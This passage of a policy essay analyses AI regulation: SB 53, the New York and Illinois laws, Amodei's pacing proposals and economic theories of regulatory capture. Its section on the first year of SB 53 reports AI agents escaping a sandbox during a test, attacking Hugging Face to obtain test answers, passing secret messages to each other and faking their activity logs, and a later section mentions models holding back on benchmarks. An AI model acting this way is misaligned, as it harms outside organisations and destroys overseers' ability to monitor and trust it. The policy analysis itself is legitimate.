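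Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It already published a safety framework, called its Responsible Scaling Policy, and system cards, which describe each model's abilities and limits at length. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. In a press release, Wiener's office likewise listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having made voluntary commitments. The legislature also found that the practice was common, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough.

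This makes it hard to accept SB 53 as an example of a law that slows frontier companies. In August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down)" frontier companies. But a law that requires Anthropic to do what it was already doing can't slow it down much. The company has to write summaries for the state and give whistleblower notices, and its lawyers will check its framework more carefully because a false statement can lead to a penalty. None of that delays a model by more than a few days, and publication can wait until release. The penalty is no great deterrent either, since by August Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 million every eight minutes.

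Anthropic's two explanations also conflict somewhat. In 2025, it argued that the law would protect careful companies from less careful competitors. In 2026, Amodei presented it as a sacrifice. Both can be partly true, because the law burdens every large frontier developer but burdens Anthropic less than a rival that had disclosed little. That advantage is an ordinary commercial reason to support the law. It isn't the kind of regulatory capture Baker fears, because the rivals that lose most are also large companies.

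A better argument for SB 53 is that it makes safety promises harder to abandon. A company under pressure can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but SB 53 requires it to announce and explain the change. This helps, though perhaps not very much. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Future of Life Institute had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or abandoning promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 permits such changes as long as the company publishes them.

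Amodei also claimed that these proposals help smaller competitors. SB 53 mostly exempts smaller companies, which helps them only if the paperwork slows down the larger ones. The act's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to compute, could help them more. If compute concentrates power, this is the provision that addresses the cause. But it takes effect only if the state budgets money for it, and even then the first step is a report with a framework for building the cluster.

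Anthropic asked for a stronger law in some ways. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted companies to give more detail about their tests and protections, and regulators to be able to update the rules. Extending the law to models below the threshold could have brought in companies like Moonshot, so it isn't obvious that this would have helped challengers.

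### The first year

Anthropic was the first major developer to say how it would comply. Its plan, published on 19 December 2025, has sections on cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Other companies had frameworks from before the law. But at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

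The hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face, the first serious test of SB 53. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack with their safety filters off. The models escaped through an unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

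The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. An earlier version of the bill might have covered more, because late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

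The fourth kind is more doubtful. The law excludes deception of the developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that this expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The state could reasonably argue that this deception fell outside the exclusion and showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could as reasonably reply that models hunting for test answers are a long way from killing 50 people.

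The public learned about the attack from the two companies and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. Those investigators could study only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Most people would expect an incident-reporting law to cover such an event. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also didn't cover later cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission. Wiener thinks that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by 24 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking California to strengthen it.

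Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active than the reporting system. In February he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, while his office investigated xAI over sexual images Grok had made of people without their consent (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

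On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading the public and of endangering it by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The main accusation is public nuisance, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). California could have used that old legal doctrine without SB 53, so the suit is poor evidence that the new law can be enforced effectively. The suit gives some support to Sacks's preference for existing liability law, though it came four months after the attack.

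The first official figures will allow a fairer judgement. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblowers' reports. If both yearly reports are nearly empty, it will be hard to tell whether little went wrong or the definitions were too narrow.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53 is meant to produce such evidence so that legislators can write better laws later. They leave California to decide several matters, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One contributor to the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the working group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out, and he now works at Anthropic. Another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency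 Services. Neither move is improper, and both the company and the state need people who understand the subject. But Baker could fairly point out that very few people know enough to write these rules, and that the companies can afford to hire them.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, says all three laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

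New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The first version resembled SB 1047, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, and a lower threshold of $5 million for distilled models. CSIS thinks legislators added the lower threshold because of DeepSeek. The final version dropped that threshold and adopted ones like California's. It also removed the whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation. But it gives companies less time to report an incident than California does, 72 hours instead of 15 days.

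Illinois went further with SB 315 in 2026. It kept California's deadlines for reporting incidents but required evaluation by an outside party, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. A frontier company that does business in all three states may therefore have to pay for the Illinois evaluation and meet New York's deadline, whatever California requires. The three laws together are thus a better example of rules that constrain frontier companies than SB 53 is by itself. But they might not last, because a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would override all three, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

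California may soon go further too. In December 2026, Washenko (2026) reported on the proposed Assure Act in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The act would bring in the auditors that legislators had dropped from SB 53. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, so some developers that SB 53 now spares could be covered.

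## Testing and slowing only the leading models

Besides California's laws, Amodei offered Baker three other ideas: stricter government tests for the best models, a private regulator like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and a slowdown only at the frontier. SB 53 covers companies based on their compute and revenue, whereas the tests and the slowdown would depend on what a model can do, so a very rich company with weaker models could avoid the strictest rules.

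### Stricter tests, and who would run them

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had urged CAISI and the White House to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier, which "differentially advantages challengers". He didn't describe the tests. CAISI might, for example, spend three days running a standard set of questions on a model behind the frontier, and 30 days having specialists try to make a frontier model break into a network or help design a virus. The challenger would then reach its customers 27 days sooner than if it faced the full test. It would lose this modest advantage once its own models reached the frontier.

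Amodei's June proposal was less favourable to challengers because it required tests for every model above a compute threshold. An inefficient developer could cross that threshold and face the full tests while still well behind the leaders. He left open whether a government agency or several private organisations, authorised and inspected by the government, would do the testing. With several testers, a company could look for the most lenient one, as sellers of mortgage bonds did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

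FINRA avoids this problem because nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public has to join it. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most rule changes. An AI body modeled on FINRA could pay specialists more and revise its tests faster than the government does.

Amodei said he supported Hassabis's ideas for such a body but did not say which ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested something similar after companies complained about how the government reviewed their models. Bessent's regulator would be independent and give companies a large say in safety reviews, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

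This design does not in itself exempt challengers, and FINRA's members include tiny brokerages as well as Wall Street banks. If an AI version enrolled only the frontier companies, challengers would avoid its fees and inspections but have no vote on rules that would bind them once they caught up. If it enrolled every AI company, challengers would have a vote but would also face the fees and inspections. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, and an AI body could do the same. But until someone decides who would belong to the body and who would run it, the idea does little to support Amodei's claim that good rules favour challengers.

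### What the White House adopted

The Trump administration chose a narrower measure. In June the president signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The next day OpenAI published its own proposals, which included a stronger CAISI that would evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI was improving itself, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

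On 4 August officials told the leading companies that they would ask them to submit a model for review before release only if it was American, closed, and state of the art at cybersecurity and hacking, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Submission was voluntary. American open-weight models were exempt, and so were Chinese ones, according to Guancha. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two sources for the exemption.

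Ramkumar's sources expected the plan to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not SpaceX or Meta. That coverage would resemble what Amodei wanted, since it would burden the three leaders and spare two of the world's richest companies because their models trailed. The plan was also more burdensome than "voluntary" suggests. Industry executives thought it would be risky to skip the review, and OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the plan.

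The exemption for open weights is harder to reconcile with Amodei's post. Eleven days after the meeting, he told Baker that the administration was reportedly going to test open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier". Most reports had contradicted this. Xinhua reported that officials might review an exempt model later if its abilities jumped, so Amodei may have relied on a report of that kind. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House didn't intend to publish the plan, so outsiders couldn't check it. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, but the administration offered voluntary tests of a few closed ones.

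The exemption also gives developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. Suppose two developers build equally good hacking models. One keeps its model closed, hands it to the government for testing and waits up to 30 days. The other publishes the weights at once without a test, although this release is more dangerous because nobody can recall them. This gap could matter quite soon, because Zhipu's open-weight model took only about five months to match Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks.

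Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office held the meeting, said that a formal regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its procedures. He was exaggerating, but an informal plan is easier to revise. It is also easier to change to favour a particular company, especially when nobody outside the meeting has read it. Amodei's analogy with courts depends on published rules, which this plan lacked.

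### From an open letter to a waiting period

"Pacing the Frontier" makes a single-sentence request about tools for pacing "automated AI development", meaning research in which AI helps to produce better AI. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reproduces the sentence. Willison counts 1,324 signatories employed by frontier companies, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

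The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, but not yet for a slowdown. OpenAI's statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for one "at some point in the future". The signatories also didn't specify which developers to slow. Amodei told Baker that Anthropic would prefer to slow only the leading models and leave the developers behind them alone. The sentence they signed is compatible with that preference, but also with slowing every developer.

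By September Amodei thought it was time to slow the leading models, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

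He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay.

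The second step is necessary because AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If OpenAI slows down, Anthropic can win its customers by carrying on, and if OpenAI carries on, Anthropic loses customers by slowing down. So both carry on, even if both would prefer a slower race. A law can change this by penalizing companies that don't slow down.

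In November, Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier more generally. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. He still opposed a pause, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable.

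Under the speed limit, a company that finished a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

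### How a wait could erase a lead

A simplified case shows how a wait might help a challenger. Suppose a leader is 180 days ahead, and each company needs its newest model to build the next one, which takes 180 days. The leader has to wait 90 days before it starts building, but the challenger doesn't have to wait. The leader does no useful research during the wait and gains nothing from its larger supply of compute.

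| Model generation | Leader finishes | Challenger finishes | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 180 | 180 days |
| Second | Day 270 | Day 360 | 90 days |
| Third | Day 540 | Day 540 | None |

If both companies take the same 180 days to build each generation, the leader loses 90 days of its lead per generation, so the lead is gone after two. The challenger has now reached the frontier, so the rule applies to it too. Both companies wait 90 days and finish the fourth generation on day 810. The rule has produced two equal leaders instead of one and also delayed the third generation, which the original leader would otherwise have finished on day 360.

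This result depends on the rule exempting the challenger, and Amodei's wording leaves it unclear whether it does. He didn't say what a model's capabilities must be significantly greater than. If he meant those of any other model, only the leader waits. If he meant those of the company's own last model, a second-placed frontier company also waits, and the gap between them stays at 180 days. Only the first reading matches what he had told Baker in August.

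A wait before release, by contrast, would cut the leader's lead in sales by a fixed amount that doesn't grow with each generation. Suppose the leader can use each model internally at once but can't sell it for 90 days. It finishes its three generations on days 0, 180 and 360 and releases them on days 90, 270 and 450. The challenger releases its own on days 180, 360 and 540. The leader is 90 days ahead in the market each time, instead of 180, but still 180 days ahead in research.

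The wait on internal use lets the leader sell its new model immediately, without hurting customers or reducing that model's revenue. But a rival could buy access to the model and use it for its own research while the leader's researchers are still waiting. Amodei's wording would forbid this, since it restricts what anyone may do with the model, though a regulator would find it much harder to monitor thousands of customers than one developer.

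The least realistic assumption is that research stops during the wait, because the leader can carry on with its previous model. If the older model lets it work at a fraction *f* of the speed it would reach with the new one, the loss per generation is:

90 × (1 − *f*) days

At half speed, the leader loses 45 days per generation, and its lead lasts four generations instead of two. At two-thirds speed, it loses 30 days per generation, and if its extra compute gains those days back, the challenger never catches up. The wait then only stops the lead from growing, which might still be worth doing if AI concentrates power as strongly as Amodei thinks.

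Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They stressed that the AI model already in use would be only slightly behind the new one. If the wait delayed the leader by 126 days and did not delay the challenger, a lead of 180 days would shrink to 54.

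*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model. If the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Both sets of estimates use the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland says the uncertainty is large. Even so, both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

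The example changes most if the challenger is Chinese, because it wouldn't have to wait after catching up. It would finish the fourth generation on day 720, 90 days before the American leader. Amodei's answer, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of a few short waits. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

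### Whether delay would cost Anthropic its lead

Sacks, who had called Amodei's idea a "DMV for AI", argued that delays in approving model releases would wipe out Anthropic's six-month lead. By the arithmetic above, a 90-day delay would halve a six-month lead in the market and leave the research lead unchanged. Anthropic would lose its whole market lead only if it waited six months while its rivals didn't wait at all, or if approval took longer with each new model, and thirty days of government access would cause neither.

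Baker's argument does not fit well with his charge that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself, because a rule that destroyed Anthropic's lead would give it little protection.

The two claims could both be true of different rivals. If every American developer had to wait six months for approval, Anthropic would lose its lead over Moonshot, which needs no American permission to publish its weights. But it would keep its lead over an American start-up, which would have to wait just as long and might run out of money first. So Sacks can consistently say that regulation would hurt Anthropic against Chinese rivals and protect it from American ones, but not that the same rule would both erase its lead over an American challenger and hold that challenger back. He might reply that Anthropic has misjudged its own interests, but that would conflict with his accusation that it is running a sophisticated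 strategy.

If American challengers don't have to wait, Sacks's claim supports Amodei's argument. Amodei told Baker that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", and Sacks was in effect saying how much it would hurt the labs.

Amodei was less consistent about this. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Yet the frontier companies would lose some advantage if challengers caught up in the meantime. Perhaps he meant their advantage over one another, since companies that slow down equally keep their places. But a company in first place has good reason to like that arrangement, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

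Investors seemed untroubled by the November announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, and a voluntary 14-day wait is much less of a burden than a compulsory 90-day one. Still, shareholders evidently didn't expect Anthropic to give up its lead.

### Deciding which models are at the frontier

A rule that binds only the best models needs a way to identify them. The White House relied on benchmarks of hacking ability, but it left "state of the art" vague enough that companies and officials might disagree about which models qualified. A developer could also train its model to do badly on a benchmark or have it hold back during the test.

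In September, Amodei considered two methods of pacing. One was to limit the compute a company uses for research into better models. The other was to block any model that reached a certain level of ability before its safety and security had caught up. By November he preferred blocking models, because it rewards companies for making them safer, as Parekh explains in a second newsletter.

Yet the first method, capping research compute, fits his August argument better. If the law set the cap at 500,000 chips, a company with a million would have to leave half of them idle or use them to serve customers, while a company with 100,000 would be unaffected. The cap would weaken the advantage that he thinks concentrates power, and it would spare challengers without anyone having to rank their models.

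An ability threshold changes the companies' ranking less. The leader has to stop when it reaches the threshold until its safeguards are good enough, and a challenger six months behind later has to do the same. If both need three months, the leader keeps its six-month lead. The challenger gains only if it needs less time, perhaps because the leader has published its safety methods. Amodei can defend the threshold as a better safety rule, since a model's danger doesn't depend on who built it, but it is a weaker remedy for concentration.

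Lifland prefers the compute cap for another reason. He doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing a model's risks is too immature. A cap requires them to count chips instead. Counting is also difficult, since a company might describe its research as customer service, but it depends less on officials' opinions.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit the day Amodei's November essay came out. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only as they show that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Any such limit would also need an agreed way to measure ability.

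One candidate is perplexity, which turns the loss from the scaling laws into a number of equally likely tokens:

perplexity = *e*^loss

Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid a company from going below a certain number until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. One clear advantage over California's compute threshold is that a perplexity limit would still cover a developer that matched a frontier model with a twentieth of the compute, if its model predicted text equally well.

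But a company could get around a perplexity limit with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text. The model might become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. The company could also let the model reason for longer, or deliberately leave it bad at predicting the kind of text in the test. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexities hard to compare, although a regulator could correct for that by measuring the error per character.

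Perplexity is therefore a poor measure on its own. A regulator could combine it with tests of hacking, biology and AI research, and treat a model as frontier if it scored highly on any of them. This would be harder to game, but it would also cover more challengers, including a small company whose model excelled only at biology.

### Whether companies may slow down together

Amodei had warned in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious obstacle is American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Customers benefit when companies compete to improve their chatbots.

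Anyone who sued over a slowdown would have to prove that the companies had agreed to it. Several chief executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, because each might sincerely think a slowdown is wise. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even ones that would limit competition. Much of what Amodei and the letter's signatories wanted was government action.

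A private deal to release better models more slowly would be much riskier, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. If challengers could carry on at full speed, the deal would harm customers less, because they could switch to a challenger as it caught up, but the leaders would still have agreed not to compete with each other.

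Regulators could issue guidance allowing companies to share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but not release dates. Even with that guidance, companies that agreed with each other to wait 90 days could probably still face private lawsuits. Anthropic can choose to wait without anyone's permission, as it did with its 14-day wait, and Congress can require all the frontier companies to wait. Without such a requirement, the companies have little room to slow down together lawfully.

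## Whether regulation with exemptions still favours large companies

Baker and Sacks suspect that an AI regulator would end up serving the largest AI companies. Amodei's main answer is to exempt smaller companies. Economists have studied this problem in other industries for more than fifty years, and an exemption addresses only part of what they found.

### Stigler's theory

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His article became the classic statement of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

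Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, protection from new competitors, help against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter makers), and fixed prices. He thought companies would usually prefer protection to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, hadn't allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules because each one costs them little. Limits on oil imports cost Americans about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Stigler thought they would have rejected the limits in a direct and informed vote, but that voting on every such question would be far too expensive.

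Stigler didn't think the biggest companies got all the benefits of regulation. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small companies having more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for small companies therefore doesn't prove that a law is free of regulatory capture. Large companies might accept the exemption to get the law passed and still end up with rules that suit them.

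### What would prove capture

An anniversary essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaimed, and later scholars have asked for better evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, the fact that a company benefits from a rule doesn't prove capture. Proving it requires explaining what the public interest was, showing that policy moved away from it, and showing that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move.

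A case from 1927 shows why they are so strict. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which protected the existing stations from competition. Many scholars assumed that the stations had arranged this, but Moss and a colleague found essentially no evidence of it, in a chapter summarised in Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion*. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision, because it kept costs down and reception clear.

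By this standard, Sacks hasn't shown that Anthropic captured anything. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Sacks accused the company in 2025 of using fear to get regulation passed. That accusation covers intent and action, but to show capture he would also have to say which rules would serve the public best and show that Anthropic had moved policy away from them. The standard may be too strict, though. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss could find hardly any undisputed cases. If almost nothing qualifies as capture, the definition will exclude some companies that did shift policy in their own favour.

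Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture, by a sum that in its simplest form is:

net benefit = benefits of the rule − its costs − the harm done by capture

Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of damage a year and costs $40 million. If companies influence the rule in ways that waste another $30 million, the public still gains $30 million and should try to fix the rule. If they waste $70 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off repealing or replacing it. Sacks tends to argue as if capture were always strong enough to leave the public worse off, but Moss and Carpenter suspect that such strong capture is rare.

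They also think companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they use it to keep out competitors. They call such weakening corrosive capture. The late cut in SB 53's maximum penalty could be an example. If AI companies obtained that cut at the public's expense, the law favours large companies without hurting start-ups, and no exemption could prevent that.

### What an exemption can and can't block

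The simplest advantage of size is that many compliance costs are fixed. A developer must write one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition. Large companies can more easily afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective, and the cost of America's 2010 banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. An exemption completely removes this disadvantage for companies below the threshold.

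Exemptions are less effective against barriers to entry, such as licences. An exempt start-up will need a licence once it outgrows the exemption, perhaps just as it begins to threaten the leaders. SB 53 creates no such barrier because nobody needs permission to release a model. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block models, which could create one.

Exempting smaller companies doesn't reduce large companies' influence over the regulator, and could increase it. If an agency oversees only five companies, its staff will work mainly with people from those five. Even without bribes, they may come to see the public interest as the companies do, which Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture. The staff will also depend on the companies for technical information. Consulting independent experts helps, but there are few of them in AI. Cuéllar, the SB 53 adviser who now works at Anthropic,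 contributed to Carpenter and Moss's book.

Large companies also gain when a rule fits what they already do. Stigler gives a crude example from the early 1930s, when railways feared competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. An AI rule could accidentally have a similar effect if it set standards that open-weight models can't meet, as Sacks predicts. An exemption would only postpone the problem until the open-weight developer grew too large to qualify.

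SB 53 is fairly safe in this respect. It turned Anthropic's existing practices into law, but each company writes its own framework, so a challenger doesn't have to copy Anthropic's. The danger would grow if legislators replaced these frameworks with detailed technical standards, which they would have to do to make the law stricter.

### A $5 million bill at three sizes

Suppose, using an invented figure, that a law costs every company it covers $5 million a year for lawyers, testing and reports. The burden would be heavier for the smaller companies it covers, because $5 million is a larger share of their revenue.

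| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if it covers only companies above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | Nothing |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $60 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

If the law covers everyone, the smallest company's burden is 600 times the largest's as a share of revenue. The exemption removes that burden, which could easily be the difference between a profit and a loss. But the small company gains almost nothing from its largest rival having to pay $5 million. Anthropic, whose revenue in August was slightly above the largest figure here, would take in that much in about 40 minutes.

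The company in the middle does worst under the exemption. It pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader, and it is closer to catching up than the start-up is. A cost of 0.83% of revenue is a nuisance. If audits and compulsory tests raised the cost to $50 million, the middle company would pay more than 8% of its revenue, while the leader would still pay less than 0.1%. Amodei's exemption therefore works better for a light law like SB 53 than for the stricter laws he has since proposed.

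Growing past the exemption threshold can also reduce a company's profit. A company with a 20% profit margin makes $100 million on revenue of $500 million. If its revenue rises to $510 million, it makes $102 million but pays $5 million for compliance, which leaves $97 million. It needs revenue of $525 million to make $100 million again. A company that triples its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $525 million in about 16 days, so the loss would hardly matter, but one growing at 2.5% a year would need two years and might prefer to stay under the threshold.

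SB 53 takes companies straight from a one-page report to the full list of duties. Legislators could instead phase the duties in, for example by requiring only a safety framework at $500 million and outside audits at $5 billion.

### French companies with 49 employees

France has a well-studied threshold of this kind at 50 employees. A company that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on its contracts, and meet several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French companies from 1995 to 2007 and focused on about 200,000 manufacturers. Many companies had 49 employees and far fewer had 50. About 12% of those with 49 stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47.

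They then estimated how costly the duties must be to produce this pattern. In units of one worker's average annual wage, their main estimate for a company with *n* workers, once *n* reaches 50, is:

cost = 0.023*n* − 0.94

A company with 50 workers pays about a fifth of one worker's wage, or 0.4% of its payroll. One with 500 pays more than ten workers' wages, or 2.1%. The share rises with size, whereas a fixed bill would take a smaller share of a larger company's payroll. Large companies lose and small ones gain, partly because weaker demand for labour holds down the wages that small companies pay. If wages could adjust freely, small companies' profits would rise by about 7% and large companies' would fall by more than 1%. But Garicano's team estimates that the country as a whole loses 3.4% of GDP, mainly because French wages don't fall easily and some people lose their jobs instead.

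Other researchers doubt that the companies really stayed small. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compares the sizes that employers declared for tax with sizes reconstructed from workers' social security records. The peak at 49 appears in the tax data but not in the social security data, so many employers apparently reported a false number. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* explains that the legal headcount is hard to calculate and that misreporting it seems to have few consequences. Garicano's team had also tried records based on individual workers, and found a smaller jump but similar costs. The loss of 3.4% of GDP still looks doubtful if much of the pattern came from false reporting.

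The French results partly support Amodei, since they show that a rule with an exemption can favour small companies over large ones. SB 53 also spares small companies, but it burdens the largest much less than the French law does. The French duties grow with every extra worker, whereas most of SB 53's duties involve documents that cost a very large company little more than they cost a medium-sized one.

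AI companies are also unlikely to keep their revenue just below $500 million. They can't easily turn customers away for a year, and splitting the company wouldn't help because the law counts affiliates' revenue. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 0.99 × 10²⁶, and by Kaplan's formula its model's prediction error would be only about 0.3% higher. The developer could also understate how much compute it used, since outsiders can rarely check, as French employers seem to have done with the number of workers they had.

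### How a privacy law helped Google and Facebook

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how a rule can help large companies through their customers. Most websites run code from outside vendors to show advertisements, count visitors or play videos. Under the GDPR, a website risked large fines for improperly sharing personal data with these vendors.

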